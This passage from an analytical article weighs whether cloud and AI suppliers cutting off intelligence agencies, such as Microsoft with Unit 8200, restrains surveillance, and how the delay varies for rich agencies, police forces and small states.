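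Owning the equipment may even be cheaper than renting a cloud. A source familiar with the Azure project told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Microsoft had cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. Other sources said that the military's servers could not hold all the data. Both accounts can be true, because an agency can pay extra for capacity that is ready now rather than wait to build its own. Sariel also seems to have been enthusiastic about the cloud.

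### The case that cutting off a customer works

The budget leaves out the time needed to replace the service, and that delay is the main reason to think that ending service restrains anyone. An agency has to order the servers, get approval to put secret data on them, and connect the model to databases that may be decades old. Engineers who understand language models and hold high security clearances are scarce, and technology companies can usually pay them more. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude, even though several rivals wanted the work.

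How much the delay matters depends on what the agency wants to know. If officers use intercepted calls to find somebody tonight, a month without transcription is a serious loss. But an agency that loses its model in March can read the same stored location histories in September, so the delay protects the people in them for only a few months. It protects them more if a rule requires the agency to delete unread data by a fixed date, since the agency might then run out of time.

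Suppliers could also refuse together. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all refused to serve Unit 8200, it would have had to build a great deal of storage before it could go on keeping everybody's calls. EFF, a digital rights group, says Google and Amazon have taken no meaningful action over their Israeli contract despite repeated requests. A joint refusal would probably work better for storage and computing power than for models, because few companies can provide storage and computing power on that scale, while an agency can keep using a model that is already on its disks.

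The strongest argument for these withdrawals is that they helped expose the surveillance. Journalists made the recordings a public issue, but Microsoft's findings made the story much harder to deny. After the August article, the Israeli army told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. Seven weeks after the article, Microsoft confirmed that the ministry had been using its AI services and its storage in the Netherlands. OpenAI's reports also gave Uyghurs and Chinese dissidents abroad some idea of who was watching them and how. A government that values secrecy may mind this exposure more than losing an account.

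Exposure might not work as well a second time, though. Berger expects that security agencies may avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones, if companies often cut them off. He thinks companies can be a useful check because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, but he wants companies to be very careful before blocking an agency's access to its stored data. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that foreign laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to the country. Unit 8200 went ahead anyway, but other agencies have now seen that a supplier can cut them off. If they store their data themselves, no supplier's employee will be able to guess what it is.

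Microsoft might have achieved more by acting faster. If it had frozen the storage on the day of the Guardian's article, the unit could not have copied the recordings out, although it might already have had backups. But that would have blocked a military's access to its intelligence during a war on the basis of a newspaper report. Microsoft instead gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate. This was fair to a customer that might have been innocent, but it also gave the unit time to move the data.

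### Rich agencies, police forces and small states

For a wealthy intelligence agency, $7.5 million is a minor expense. Such an agency already has secure buildings, cleared engineers and usually its own copy of the data. Losing a supplier might delay its work by some months, lower the quality and perhaps cause some embarrassment. It could hardly stop the NSA or Unit 8200 from reading records they already hold.

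A local police force is in a weaker position, though not for lack of computing power. One of the servers above could process the social-media posts of 20,000 residents, at 50,000 tokens per person, in about 14 hours. But the force may have nobody who can collect the posts, set up the model and keep it running, so it is more likely to subscribe to a product in which the vendor supplies the data, the model and the search page. If the vendor closes the account, the force loses the data as well as the software. Finding a rival vendor would then matter more than being able to download a model.

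Most governments could afford the costs in the table, but a small state with few AI engineers may have to hire a foreign contractor, who could also refuse or be slow. A model may also be poor at the local language. The timing of a withdrawal could matter a great deal there. If a government wants to identify the organisers of this month's protests, a delay of half a year may protect them, unless it keeps the messages and reads them later.
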